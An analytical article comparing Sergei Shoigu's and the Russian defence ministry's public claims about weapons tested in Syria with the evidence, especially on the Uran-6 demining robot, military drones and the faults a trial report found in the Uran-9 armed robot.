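# Sergei Shoigu's statements on military robots tested in Syria, including the Uran-9

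## Syria as a weapons test, and how Shoigu reported the results

Sergei Shoigu was Russia's defence minister from November 2012 until May 2024, when President Vladimir Putin made him secretary of the Security Council, which advises the president on national security. He still held that post on 2 December 2026 (Vedomosti, *Шойгу*, 2026). Shoigu ran the ministry when Russia went to war in Syria, and for years afterwards he described that war as, among other things, a successful test of new Russian weapons. The ministry also sent robots there: the Uran-6, an unarmed mine-clearing machine, and the Uran-9, which is armed with a cannon and anti-tank missiles.

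Russia began its operation on 30 September 2015, flying from the Hmeimim airfield in Latakia province to support the Syrian government's ground forces, according to The Moscow Times' *Syrian Operation Reveals Russian Military Equipment's Shortcomings*. By Russian estimates, President Bashar al-Assad's government then controlled about a tenth of the country. In *Russian Lessons Learned in Syria*, a study for the American research organisation MITRE, Timothy Thomas (2020) gives four motives for Russia's intervention: to save Assad, keep Russia's bases and influence in the region, counter the West, and fight extremists in Syria before they could reach Russia.

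Weapons testing is not among the four. Russian Defense Policy's *MOD Collegium on 2015* records that in December 2015 Putin denied that Russia had intervened to train its forces and try out new systems, though he called both "important". Aleksandr Golts, a military analyst outside the government, took a similar view in Michigan Public's *Russian Defense Minister Says His Military Has Tested 162 Weapons In Syria*, treating the trials as a bonus rather than the reason for the intervention.

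Once the war was under way, the ministry had both technical and commercial reasons to test weapons in it. Interfax's *New Russian weapons successfully tested in drills, Syria* (2016) reports that in March 2016 Putin called combat "the strictest, hardest test" and expected the experience to help engineers correct existing weapons and design the next generation. The Soufan Center, an American research organisation, counts higher arms sales among Russia's aims in Syria and notes that Russia openly advertised how its weapons performed there. The ministry's test results therefore had two audiences, and it had reason to tell the engineers about faults but not the customers.

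### Ground robots, remote control and autonomy

A ground robot, or unmanned ground vehicle, is a land vehicle with no crew aboard. Its own software drives it, or a person operates it by remote control, using a radio link to steer it and fire any weapons it carries. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine moves, finds targets or acts without an operator's commands. It can vary by function, so a vehicle might follow a route by itself but still need a person to pick every target.

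The difference between remote control and autonomy matters when judging a trial, because a remotely controlled robot depends on its radio link. If buildings, hills or jamming cut the link, the operator can no longer steer or shoot. A more autonomous robot could keep operating for a while, but its software would have to handle rubble and distinguish soldiers from bystanders.

In 2017 P. A. Dul'nev, writing in the journal of Russia's Academy of Military Science, proposed a family of robots for fighting in cities, which Thomas summarises. Heavy robots with tank-like armour would attack strongpoints and break through minefields, and medium ones would cover the flanks. Lighter robots would scout and guard command posts, and a small carrier of up to 100 kilograms would support the assault troops, for instance with explosives. Dul'nev also listed what Russia still lacked, including jam-free radio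 channels and a way for robots to exchange information. Each existing model had its own control system, which made it hard for groups of robots to work together.

### The running totals

Shoigu gave an early total on 22 December 2016, in a speech to the ministry's board. He said, as translated in Russian Defense Policy's *What They Got* (2017), that the armed forces had tested 162 types of modern and modernised weapons in combat and that these had shown "high effectiveness". He cited Su-30SM and Su-34 aircraft, Mi-28N and Ka-52 helicopters, precision munitions and sea-launched cruise missiles, but did not mention robots. He added that combat had exposed faults not found in trials on test ranges, and that the ministry had stopped buying 10 types until the faults were fixed.

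Shoigu repeated the same two numbers to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 22 February 2017. He now said the 10 had performed below expectations, and RFE/RL's *Russian Defense Chief Says New Weapons Tested In Syria Campaign* quotes him as saying "only 10". The news agency AP noted that he did not identify them.

By 22 December 2017 the count had reached 215 types, which Shoigu called most of Russia's military equipment. This time he also reported 702 "defects and problems", 99 percent of which had been eliminated, according to the translation in MEMRI's *Putin At The Expanded Meeting Of The Defense Ministry Board* (2018). The ministry, rather than Shoigu, gave the next figure, 231 types, in August 2018, according to The National's *Russia says over 63,000 troops have fought in Syria*. The Soufan Center called the details in the ministry's video specific but impossible to corroborate.

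Shoigu discussed the weapons tests again in a speech to lawmakers on 11 March 2019, which Vladimir Isachenkov (2019) described in *Syria Campaign Showcases Russia's Revived Military Might, Says Defense Minister* as a boast about six years in office. The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Is Bigger and Stronger Than in 2012, Defense Minister Says* lists 316 "pieces" of equipment as tested in Syria, whereas Shoigu's earlier speeches had counted types.

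Shoigu gave his fullest public account six months later, in a long interview published by the newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets on 22 September 2019. It was his first with a mainstream Russian paper in seven years as minister, according to Mark Galeotti (2019), in *Is This Russia's Next Leader?*. Interfax's *Over 300 samples of weapons perfected after Syrian operation* quotes him as saying that Russia had "fine-tuned" more than 300 types of weapons using what it learned in Syria. He also said that Russia had stopped producing and using 12 others that had at first looked promising. TASS, the state news agency, paraphrased this as "some 300" refined and 12 taken out of production and service. The interview was hardly a neutral assessment, as Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Completes Massive Tsentr 2019 War Games With Enhanced Chinese Participation* describes Shoigu praising his own record in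 restoring Russia's military might.

In July 2021, Shoigu told workers at the helicopter maker Rostvertol that Russian forces had tested "more than 320 types of different weapons" in Syria, including their helicopters, according to TASS's *Over 320 types of weapons tested in operation in Syria*. On 30 August 2021, he told a YouTube channel that "we have tested all the weapons, except for easy-to-understand versions". The headline of TASS's report on the interview, *All of Russia's latest weapons tested in Syria, says defense chief*, omits the exception and adds the word "latest", which changes the claim somewhat. Shoigu presumably meant that simple weapons needed no trial in combat, but he did not name any in the quoted remark.

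### Repairs in the field

Shoigu gave more detail about how the faults were fixed. In the 2019 interview, as Interfax quotes it, he said that more than 70 enterprises at one point had representatives working in Syria at the same time, including engineers and designers "who fixed all flaws on the spot". Putin then gave direct instructions to refine particular features of some weapons.

Shoigu's example was the Kalibr, a cruise missile that Russian ships and submarines fire. Crews had needed so long to load the mission data that the target could get away before launch. Shoigu said the loading time fell "dramatically" after the changes, but he gave no figures for before or after.

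The halt in purchases that Shoigu announced in 2016 added commercial pressure, since a manufacturer could not sell the ministry more of a faulty weapon until it had dealt with the fault. Putin, as cited by Thomas, gave different numbers for the same system, saying that 1,200 representatives of 57 defence enterprises helped to remove 99 percent of the defects. The two counts of enterprises may refer to different moments, so they need not conflict.

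This is a sensible way to improve a weapon. A designer who watches a machine break down in the desert learns things that a written report might leave out, and the Kalibr example is specific enough to be believable. But some faults are much easier to fix in the field than others. A technician can replace a broken part or change a setting on the spot. A radio with too little range, or a gun that cannot stay on target while the vehicle moves, may need a new design and then a new trial. Shoigu's figure of 99 percent does not separate the easy repairs from the hard ones. One percent of 702 is about seven faults, and nobody outside the ministry could tell whether those were minor or serious enough to make a weapon unusable in combat.

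Shoigu also did not mention any outside check. In his account, the ministry or its suppliers found the faults, fixed them and declared them fixed. Thomas observes that only media under Russian and Syrian control provided first-hand commentary on the conflict.

### What the totals leave out

Shoigu never defined "tested" in these statements. The word could cover both a bomber that flew hundreds of missions and a vehicle that soldiers drove out a few times while its makers watched. He also gave no standard for the verdicts "high effectiveness" and "below expectations".

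What counted as one item was also loosely defined. Thomas writes that more than 600 "pieces of equipment" were tested in Syria, about twice the highest total Shoigu had given by then. Thomas's examples range from long-range bombers to a pontoon bridge, body armour and a small camera that a soldier fires into the air with a hand-held launcher. If Shoigu's list was similar, the camera and the bomber each counted as one item. Aircraft probably made up a large part of his total, since Thomas cites a ministry figure of 68 types of aviation equipment tested in battle.

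Some weapons that Shoigu called successes also had reported faults. He said in December 2016 that the sea-launched cruise missiles had confirmed their characteristics, and a year later that every long-range missile had hit its assigned target. But he later said that one of them, the Kalibr, had a fault that could let the target get away before the missile was fired. He also named the Su-34 aircraft as a success, though Thomas reports problems with its onboard electronics and software. These faults do not prove that Shoigu's praise was false, since a missile can be accurate once launched and still be slow to prepare. But his verdicts were too broad to reveal such weaknesses, even serious ones.

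These figures do not show whether the failure rate fell, because they count different outcomes. The ministry had stopped buying 10 of the 162 types (about 6 percent) for the time being, while the 12 out of 316 in the March 2019 figures (just under 4 percent) were weapons it had given up altogether. Some of the 10 may have ended up among the 12, or none of them.

If the "more than 300" fine-tuned types and the 316 tested ones come from the same list, Russian engineers changed nearly everything that the forces tried out in Syria. The changes may have been tiny or drastic, since "fine-tuned" covers both. A robot that performed poorly but stayed in development could be among the 300, and Shoigu could have counted it as an improvement without saying anything untrue.

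The sources give little detail about which weapons these were. A source close to the ministry told Vedomosti in December 2016 that the 10 included air-launched cruise missiles, communications equipment and systems for intercepting radio signals, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ten types of Russian weapons didn't work well in Syria*. This anonymous source gave only those three broad classes, with no specific models and no robots. Neither Interfax nor TASS names any of the 12 in its report on the 2019 interview, and the one weapon they do name, the Kalibr, is among those that Russia improved and kept. Both agencies condensed a long conversation, so Shoigu may have said more about the 12 elsewhere in it.

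These reports therefore do not show whether any robot was among the 10 or the 12, or whether every robot passed. It is also unclear whether the early totals included the armed robots. Thomas cites a 2018 Russian article saying that the authorities disclosed the presence of some equipment in Syria, including the Uran "robot tanks", only after it had returned to Russia. Someone listening to Shoigu in the Duma in February 2017 could not have known whether any of the 162 types was an armed robot.

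## Mine-clearing robots and drones

Russia sent its mine-clearing robots to Syria openly. The Syrian army retook Palmyra from Islamic State on 27 March 2016. Three days later, TASS reported an announcement by the ministry's press office that Russian sappers (military engineers who clear mines) would use the Uran-6 there. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, also describes Russian teams bringing Uran-6 robots to the city.

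### How the robots work

The Uran-6 is a six-tonne tracked machine that pushes a heavy tool across mined ground to detonate or break up the explosives. One operator watches the ground ahead and behind through four cameras on the vehicle, according to Army Technology's *Uran-6*. The operator's console and backpack together weigh no more than 15 kilograms, according to Rosoboronexport's *Uran-6*, the sales page of Russia's state arms exporter. The exporter lists five interchangeable tools: a flail, a rotary tiller, a roller, a bulldozer blade, and a second blade with a gripper that can move objects of up to a tonne. A crew with a crane can change tools in the field within 20 minutes. Army Recognition's *Uran-6 UGV MRTK-R* describes the machine as a version of the Croatian MV-4.

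Published figures for the control range differ. Army Technology gives one kilometre, while Army Recognition gives both one kilometre and 1,500 metres in the same description. Rosoboronexport, the exporter, claims only 800 metres in the open and 300 metres in built-up areas. Its figures are probably the most accurate, since a seller has little reason to understate its product's range.

The other two robots, the Scarab and the Sphera, are much smaller and only inspect. According to Defence Blog's *Russian troops now using small-scale robots in Syria*, the Scarab is a wheeled platform with high-resolution cameras, a thermal camera and a microphone. The Sphera is a ball about the size of a baseball with 360-degree cameras. Both send pictures and sound by radio to an operator, who can look into a dangerous or cramped place before anyone enters it. Neither carries a tool for destroying mines in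 Defence Blog's description, but *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021) lists both as short-range demining vehicles.

### What Shoigu and the engineers said

Shoigu described the mine clearance in Palmyra at a meeting with military commanders on 12 April 2016. He said sappers had cleared more than 182 hectares and found 2,987 explosive devices since 1 April. Army Recognition's *Russian sappers demined over 180 hectares of Palmyra since April 1* (2016) quotes him in English as saying the detachment was "looking for and lifting mines, using up-to-date robotic equipment". Another English version, from TASS, has "modern robotic systems". In these reports, Shoigu did not name a model or say how much of the 182 hectares the robots cleared.

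In May 2016, about six weeks after mine clearing began in Palmyra, Valery Varlamov, an official at the arms exporter Rosoboronexport, cited the Uran-6's effectiveness there as a reason to sell it abroad, according to Al Defaiya's *Rosoboronexport Plans to Export Anti-Mine Robot Uran-6* (2016). Speaking at an arms fair in Jordan, he added that foreign customers would later be able to buy a combat version.

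In October 2017, Valery Ovdiyenko, who commanded the mine-clearing detachment in Palmyra, said that the equipment had shown "reliable operation in adverse climatic conditions" under intensive use, according to TASS's *Russia’s new mine-clearing hardware gets high praise in Syria*. His assessment covered the Uran-6, a ground-penetrating radar and other devices together, and included no count of breakdowns for any of them. Ovdiyenko also said that robots helped to avoid further damage to historical sites, according to DefenseMirror's *Russian Army Engineers De-mined 24,065 Explosive Objects in Syria's Palmyra* (2017). That sounds more like the small inspection robots than a six-tonne machine that churns up the soil.

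On 22 May 2018 Lieutenant-General Yuri Stavitsky, the chief of Russia's engineering troops, said that all three robots had "been tested in Syria" and that work on accepting them for service was planned for that year, as quoted in TASS's *Russia to accept advanced robotic mine-clearing vehicles in 2018* (2018). Acceptance for service, the formal step by which the forces adopt a weapon, came late for the Uran-6. The manufacturer, 766 UPTK, had delivered two machines to the Southern Military District in November 2015, according to Army Technology, and Shoigu had said two months before Stavitsky spoke that mine-clearing robots were already in serial production. Even in 2021, Bendett and colleagues described the Uran-6 as only starting to enter service with engineer battalions and demining units.

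### How much ground the Uran-6 cleared

The Uran-6 cleared more than 50 hectares in Palmyra, Aleppo and Deir ez-Zor, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Forming First Robotic Military Units* (2021), which takes the figure from a Russian military weekly. Shoigu said Russian sappers cleared a total of more than 6,500 hectares in Syria over five years, and Russkiy Mir Foundation's *Russian sappers cleared 6.5 thousand hectares in Syria* names the same three cities. By these figures, the robot cleared slightly less than 0.8 percent of the total area.

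The two numbers may cover different dates, and they probably count different things. Ovdiyenko's total for Palmyra, 2,339 hectares over 2016 and 2017, was for land that engineers had "checked and cleared", which would include ground where they looked and found nothing. The detachment also cleared the city twice, so some land may be counted twice. The robot's 50 hectares are more likely to be ground it physically worked over. Even if the sappers' total were ten times too high, however, the Uran-6's share would still be under 8 percent.

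On 6 April 2016, the ministry reported in a daily bulletin that sappers had cleared 20 hectares of Palmyra's historical part in 24 hours, including three hectares with robots, according to Sputnik's *Russian Sappers Clear 152 Mines in Syria's Palmyra in Past 24 Hours* (2016). The robots' share was 15 percent, far above the long-run figure. If they had kept up that share across the 234 hectares that the Russian military reported clearing by late April, they would have covered about 35 hectares in the first three weeks alone. Either the Uran-6 did most of its Syrian work at the start, or the bulletin described a day when robots cleared an unusually large share.

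According to Army Technology, the Uran-6 clears a strip 1.72 metres wide at two kilometres an hour, or about a third of a hectare an hour. At that rate, one machine could cover the 50 hectares in roughly 145 hours, or about a month of five-hour shifts. Turns, overlapping strips and stops would make real work take longer, but 50 hectares is still a small area for several machines over several years.

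The Uran-6, a tracked vehicle two metres wide, was unsuitable for much of the work because it could not be used on staircases. By 5 May 2016 sappers had cleared 8,500 buildings and other structures in Palmyra, Stavitsky told TASS (2016), and had found booby traps and devices that explode when disturbed. According to Mine Action Review's independent survey, *Clearing the Mines 2020* (2020), Russia used manual teams supported by dogs and Uran-6 robots. The survey found no comprehensive information on the results of clearance anywhere in Syria, and noted that a Russian military centre had reported clearing more than 3,000 hectares without saying over what period.

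### Known limits of the Uran-6

Rosoboronexport claims that the Uran-6 clears mines with a probability of up to 98 percent. A www1.ru report (2024) on footage from the ministry's television channel gives up to 95 percent for the Uran-6 and a crewed vehicle used alongside it. At best, those rates would leave 20 to 50 of every 1,000 mines in the ground. Sappers therefore still have to walk the area. They scout it first, send in the robot for the most dangerous pass, then search again and blow up whatever remains. Army Recognition describes the robot as "still not fully trusted" for this reason.

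The Uran-6 also seems to have struggled with large mines. Army Technology says that it can clear charges equivalent to one to four kilograms of TNT, though it can survive a much bigger blast. In the same May 2018 remarks, Stavitsky said that Russia was developing a separate robot for anti-tank mines based on its experience in Syria, which suggests that the Uran-6 had not handled them well.

The most useful outside assessment of the Uran-6 came from Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, after Russia had taken the robot to Ukraine. In Popular Science's *Russia’s mine-clearing robot has its safety limitations*, Bendett put the operator "no more than several hundred feet" from the vehicle, well short of a kilometre. Russian forces therefore used the robot only on ground they had already secured, and human sappers did most of the demining on foot. Bendett was judging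 from Russian videos of a later war, so his assessment is not direct evidence about the Syrian trials, but it agrees with the exporter's figure of 300 metres in built-up areas.

Russian engineers evidently saw the distance as a problem too. They modified the Uran-6 after Syria and again after its use in Ukraine, and the second upgrade included communications equipment for a longer control range, according to Army Recognition's *Russian Uran-6 robotic demining UGV undergoing modernization following Ukraine war experience* (2023).

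### Drones over Syria

Shoigu had a stronger case when he praised drones. In December 2015 he told the ministry's board that the Syrian operation had shown them to be "irreplaceable", and that the forces now had 1,720 modern drones, up from 180 in 2011, TASS (2015) reported. By early 2017 he put the total at more than 2,000, according to AIN's *Russian UAVs Find Combat Missions over Syria* (2017). TASS's *Combat robots for Russian troops to go into serial production this year* (2018) reported that on 15 March 2018, in an answer mainly about combat robots, he said the army had had just 160 drones several years earlier and now operated almost 1,800.

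Oddly, the fleet shrinks by some 200 drones between 2017 and 2018. Losses, the retirement of old models or a different way of counting could each explain the drop. Nearly all of the growth that Shoigu described in 2018 had already happened by December 2015, when the Syrian operation was ten weeks old, so Russia had built most of this fleet before it could learn much from the war. The totals count the drones the forces owned and don't measure how well they worked.

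The drones' use in Syria is better documented than that of the ground robots. Two American officials reported Russian surveillance flights at the start of the deployment, before any other Russian air operations there were known, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Sends Drone Aircraft on Surveillance Missions in Syria*. AIN's *Extent of Russian UAV Use Over Syria Revealed* (2017) reports that Shoigu's ministry had sent about 80 drones by 2017, which had made more than 14,000 flights. In May 2022 the ministry put the total at more than 58,000 flights and 377,000 hours, according to TASS's *Russian army to have strategic drones soon*. That averages about six and a half hours a flight.

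The drones were used mainly for reconnaissance, including finding targets for aircraft and artillery. Soldiers used the four-kilogram Eleron-3 to search for targets nearby, while the larger Orlan-10 could circle for up to 16 hours. Some versions of the Orlan-10 also jammed mobile phones. The Forpost, a Russian-built copy of an Israeli drone, weighed about 450 kilograms. AIN's *Russia Advances UAV Forces, Sheds Light on Syrian Experiences* (2019) mentions Eleron-3s lost to technical failures and rebel fire, but the ministry ordered more of them in an improved version.

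Russia lacked a drone that could attack. AIN reports that crewed aircraft carried out all 5,682 Russian airstrikes in January and February 2017, because none of the drones seen in Syria appeared to have weapons. Bendett and colleagues write that the military "acutely felt" the lack of long-range strike drones and had to risk pilots instead.

In a broadcast on 26 August 2021 that was otherwise largely about progress since Syria, Shoigu conceded that Russian forces had lacked combat drones early in the campaign. TASS's *Strike robots to participate in Zapad-2021 Russia-Belarus joint strategic drills* (2021) quotes him as saying that the lack of these drones had sometimes caused difficulties, "but today we can say that we have them". The admission is believable because it went against his interest and matches what outside observers had seen years before.

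The second half of that sentence, "We have them," was only just true in August 2021. The ministry had by then confirmed that the Orion, a one-tonne armed drone, had flown strike missions in Syria (Fedutinov, *Russia confirms Orion UAV strikes in Syria*). But the manufacturer had delivered the first set only in April 2020, more than four years into the war. *Russian Military Drones* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2023) describes the Orion as still in research and development at the beginning of 2022. Both accounts can be right if Russia had a few working armed drones but no fleet of them.

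Syria was also a relatively easy place to fly drones. Bendett suggests in *To Robot or Not to Robot?* (2022) that the Russian military may have trained its drone units to face opponents like those in Syria and underestimated Ukraine's air defences, which shot down many drones early in the invasion.

### Why mine clearing is easier than fighting

Mines don't move, so the Uran-6 can cross a field at walking pace or slower while its operator studies the camera image. The robot can stop if the operator is unsure or the radio link fails. A failed link usually just delays the work until someone restores the signal or recovers the vehicle. A missed mine is dangerous, but the sappers who follow may still find it.

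An armed robot has none of these advantages. Its targets move, hide and shoot back, so the operator has to find them quickly, often through a narrow camera view. If the robot stops mid-battle, it becomes a target and leaves the soldiers relying on its fire without support. An armed robot also needs a longer control range, because an operator 300 metres behind it would be within the enemy's reach. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) similarly argues that the problems of ground robots matter less in support work such as mine clearing than in infantry combat.

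Drones avoid part of the difficulty because, at altitude, few obstacles block the signal between them and their operators. The Orlan-10 can send live pictures from 120 kilometres away. Beyond that distance it can follow a route programmed before take-off, a simple form of autonomy that works because there are few obstacles in the air. Ground robots have more obstacles in the path of their signals, and Jamestown Foundation notes that the weather can also interrupt the link to Russian ones.

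The sappers in Palmyra also had guards, which an attacking force would lack. Shoigu said in April 2016 that special forces were protecting the detachment while it worked.

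## The Uran-9: official praise and the trial report

766 UPTK, which makes the Uran-6, designed the Uran-9 to scout for infantry and support them with fire, particularly in towns. In May 2018 officials praised its performance in Syria. A month earlier, a researcher at one of the ministry's institutes had reported that it could not do its job there.

### Weapons and controls

The Uran-9 looks like a small tank. It is 5.12 metres long and weighs about 10 tonnes unloaded, according to Army Technology's *Uran-9*. Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018) gives its weight as 12 tonnes. Its steel armour stops small-arms fire and shell splinters but may not stop heavy machine-gun fire or rocket-propelled grenades, according to The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*.

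The turret carries a 30 mm automatic cannon, for use against infantry and light vehicles, and a 7.62 mm machine gun. The robot has four Ataka anti-tank missiles with a range of 400 metres to six kilometres. It can also fire Shmel rockets, which the Russian military calls flamethrowers, at people sheltering in buildings or trenches up to a kilometre away.

An operator and a commander control the robot from an armoured six-wheeled KamAZ truck. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) gives the intended control range as three kilometres, or up to six for a team of robots. The team presumably achieves the longer range by relaying signals from one robot to another.

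The Uran-9 also has some autonomy. Army Technology describes a mode in which it follows a preset route, steers around obstacles and finds targets by itself. But the commander in the truck decides whether to fire, according to The Independent's *Victory Day 2018* (2018).

### What officials said in spring 2018

On 15 March 2018 someone at a public forum asked Shoigu whether remote-controlled machines might soon do the fighting, with soldiers operating them. According to TASS, Shoigu replied, "Why in the near future?" and said this was already happening. He added that trials of combat robots were "nearing completion" and that he hoped serial production would start that year.

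Shoigu did not name a model in these remarks. Interfax lists several he could have meant, including the Nerekhta, a machine-gun robot that a ministry official had said the troops would receive. Shoigu probably also had the Uran-9 in mind. *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots* (Bendett, 2018) reports that the next day Major General Alexander Mironov, who ran the ministry's research directorate, announced that the Uran-9's official tests would end in 2018. Interfax notes that Zvezda, the ministry's television channel, had already reported in spring 2017 that the tests were in their final stages.

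Andrei Anisimov, a senior research officer at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, presented the Syrian results at a conference at the naval academy in St Petersburg on 3–6 April. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, he reported that the Uran-9 had been unable to perform its assigned tasks. The English-language press did not report his findings until June.

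On 18 April Shoigu named the Uran-9 among the new weapons that would appear in the Victory Day parade on Red Square. He said they would soon reach the armed forces, according to TASS's *Russia's WWII Victory Day parade to showcase advanced weaponry*, which quotes nothing from him about Syria. It is not known whether Anisimov's results had reached Shoigu by then. Five days later Bendett, a specialist in Russian military robots, wrote that only the Uran-6 had seen operational use among the three unmanned vehicles Shoigu had named, as he did not yet know that the Uran-9 had been to Syria.

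On 6 May the ministry said that "most of the novelties" in the Victory Day parade had been tested in Syria, according to Army Recognition's *Russia will display weapons used in Syria during Victory Day Parade*. The state news agency RIA Novosti then reported much warmer praise from the ministry for both Uran robots, which Bendett translated for Defense News as "well-proven in Syria". The Russian is stronger, since the adverb *otlichno* means "excellently".

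Deputy defence minister Yuri Borisov confirmed the Syrian tests in the same RIA Novosti report. In remarks carried by Zvezda, he said that both robots had shown their abilities well there and that the forces were still operating them on a trial basis to find the shortcomings that any new technology has. His assessment was milder than the ministry's praise and allowed for problems, but he gave little indication of how extensive they were.

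The praise for the Uran-9 in Syria came from the ministry and Borisov. Shoigu's reported remarks in March and April were about trials, production and a parade. As minister, he was responsible for the ministry's announcements, but they were not his own statements.

### Control range and loss of control

Anisimov's most damaging finding was that, among low-rise buildings, the radio link gave operators steady control of the robot from an average distance of only 300 to 500 metres, or 10 to 17 percent of the intended three kilometres. *Russia's Much-Hyped Robot Tank Is Actually Steaming Hot Garbage* (Keller, 2018) gives the intended range as 2,800 metres, which barely changes these percentages. The published findings give no figure for open ground, where the link may have worked better.

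The truck therefore had to follow the robot from street to street, exposing the two people inside to the danger the Uran-9 was supposed to spare them.

The link was unreliable even within this distance. Anisimov counted 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute and two lasting up to an hour and a half. Keller says it is unclear what "loss of control" meant in practice, but takes it to mean that the robot stopped working rather than ran amok.

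Even a minute without control could be fatal in a firefight, and an hour and a half is long enough for the enemy to capture the robot. Anisimov's published findings do not give the causes of the interruptions. If buildings blocked the signal, a stationary robot would stay cut off until the operators moved their truck, which could explain how a brief interruption became a long one.

The 19 incidents lasted at most three hours and 17 minutes in total, with the two long ones accounting for three hours. The failure rate can't be calculated from this because the total operating time is unknown. If the robots ran for 20 hours, they could have been out of control for as much as 16 percent of the time. If they ran for 200 hours, the figure would be less than 2 percent. That would be far less alarming, but still a problem if the link tended to fail when the robot moved among buildings, where it was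 supposed to fight.

### Suspension and sights

The running gear also broke down. Anisimov named the suspension springs and the support and guide rollers, which carry the track and keep it in place. Defence Blog concludes that the chassis was unsuitable for prolonged ground combat and needed frequent repairs in the field. A tank's crew can sometimes fix a track themselves, but mechanics have to go out to a robot, possibly under fire, so breakdowns can endanger the people it was meant to protect.

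StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2019) suggests that poor visibility made this worse, causing operators to drive into rubble and tree stumps that a driver on board would have avoided. It gives no source, so the claim is best treated as an informed guess. It is consistent with the published page of Anisimov's report, which describes the picture on the operators' screens as monochrome and low-resolution.

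Operators could find and identify targets through the robot's sights only up to two kilometres away. Army Technology lists ranges of six kilometres by day and three at night, but these are for detecting and tracking a target, which is easier than identifying it, so the figures are not fully comparable. A gunner still needs to identify a target before firing. The Ataka missile can fly six kilometres, so the operators could not identify targets in about the outer two thirds of its range. An enemy with better sights could attack the robot from too far away for its operators to recognise the threat.

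A separate device, the OCH-4 optical station, was supposed to detect enemy sights and observation instruments, which can warn operators that a sniper or missile crew is watching. In Syria it failed to detect this equipment and produced numerous false signals from the ground and the air. This may have been worse than having no detector, because the operators had to spend time on false alarms and could not trust the absence of an alarm.

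### Guns that worked only at a halt

Anisimov recorded six "delays" and one failure of the 30 mm cannon. By "delays", Anisimov more likely meant that the cannon stopped firing than that it was slow to fire. Russian gunners use the word, *zaderzhka*, for a stoppage such as a jam, and the report lists the six cases under unstable operation of the gun itself. Among English-language accounts, The National Interest describes slow responses to the command to fire, and StrategyPage writes of waits of up to a minute.

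The two faults need different repairs, since a slow command suggests a problem with the radio link or the software, while a jam suggests one with the gun or its ammunition feed. Jams are also harder to deal with on a robot because nobody is in the turret to clear them. As with the lost signals, the seven cases give no failure rate because the number of rounds fired is unknown.

The published page of the report also lists eight faults in the launch circuits of the anti-tank missiles, more than the cannon had, and two failures of the sight's thermal channel, which operators need at night. Most English-language accounts leave these out.

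The Uran-9 could also fire only when stationary. Tanks usually have stabilisers, which keep the gun and sights pointing at a target while the hull pitches over rough ground. Anisimov reported that the Uran-9's weapons and sights had no stabilisers. This contradicts Army Technology, which describes the cannon as "stabilised". The manufacturer may have planned a stabiliser that the machines in Syria lacked, or the description may be wrong.

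To shoot, the operator therefore had to halt a lightly armoured vehicle within sight of the enemy and search for the target using a poor picture. While moving, the robot could not defend itself with its cannon or provide covering fire for infantry advancing alongside it, when they need it most.

Unlike the short control range, testers could have seen this weakness on a practice range at home, without a war, and there were public signs of it. Bendett went back to a video of the Uran-9 at a test site and noticed that it fired its machine gun on the move but its cannon only when it had stopped. The site was a large field with few obstacles, which would also have hidden the trouble with the radio link.

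### Where and when the trials took place

Nobody outside the Russian military is known to have seen the Uran-9 in Syria. Bendett told Defense News in May 2018 that he had come across only one supposed sighting, a blurry photograph that turned out to show a modified Syrian government T-55, an old Soviet tank. He found it odd that Russian media had shown the Uran-6 at work in Syria but not the Uran-9, since the country was so proud of it. He thought the tests might have taken place in secret.

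There was some reason for suspicion. The military had said that another armed robot, the Soratnik, was tested in "near-combat conditions" and in great heat, which many people took to mean Syria. Bendett pointed out that Russia has its own hot desert near the Caspian Sea.

The evidence of testing in Syria is stronger for the Uran-9. Borisov, who praised the robot, and Anisimov, who listed its faults, both said its trials took place there. Both worked for the ministry, so their accounts are not fully independent. But Anisimov was a researcher reporting to specialists, and he had little reason to invent a foreign trial to make a Russian weapon look bad. The trials very probably took place in Syria, but the town is unknown, and so is whether the robot ever fired at an enemy. The National Interest's *Russia Confirms a Revolutionary New Tank Was Sent to Syria* called its role in combat unclear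 in May 2018. Anisimov's report refers to combat missions, but that could include driving through a recently captured district.

The published dates conflict. StrategyPage writes that Russia sent two Uran-9s in 2016, again without a source. In January 2017, the Russian defence journalist Viktor Murakhovsky said only that he did not rule out their appearing in Syria, according to Sputnik's *Russia Mulls Sending Uran-9 Combat Robots to Syria* (2017). He spoke of the Soratnik and the Nerekhta as already there. Murakhovsky may not have known about a secret deployment, but his remark makes the 2016 date somewhat less likely.

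Business Insider's *Russia's Uran-9 robot tank reportedly performed horribly in Syria* (2018) says the robot arrived "in May", apparently meaning May 2018. That is impossible, because Anisimov had already presented the results in April. The writer probably confused the deployment with Borisov's confirmation of it. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) gives May 2017, which is possible. But it repeats whole phrases from the Business Insider article, so it may have taken the month from there and supplied a more plausible year. The only firm limit on the date is that the trials ended before the conference in early April 2018.

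### How far to trust the report

Anisimov's report is the best available evidence on the Uran-9 in Syria. He worked for the institution that had sent the robot there and planned to adopt it, yet he described its faults. He included counts and distances, while the ministry only praised the robot. Defence Blog reproduced a page of the report, so readers did not have to rely on a journalist's summary.

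The published report omits the operating hours, the number of robots and any description of the missions they failed. Bendett called it a "candid admission" but qualified the conclusions he drew from it with "if true". His account includes conclusions and proposals that Defence Blog's lacks, so he probably had a longer version of the paper.

Most of the other coverage adds no evidence. Keller and The National Interest both cite Defence Blog, and Business Insider cites Popular Mechanics, which cites Defence Blog. The findings changed slightly as they were repeated, and Business Insider's version refers to high-rise buildings instead of low-rise ones.

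One source contradicted Anisimov. In September 2018 an unnamed person in the Russian defence industry told the military publisher Jane's that the robot had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment" in Syria, as quoted in C4Defence's *Russia’s Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018). Task & Purpose dismissed the claim, which is open to doubt because the source gave no figures and the industry was trying to sell the robot abroad. The same person also partly confirmed Anisimov's findings by saying that engineers were working to improve the robot's range, response time and data bandwidth. Range was Anisimov's main complaint, and more bandwidth could help with the poor picture.

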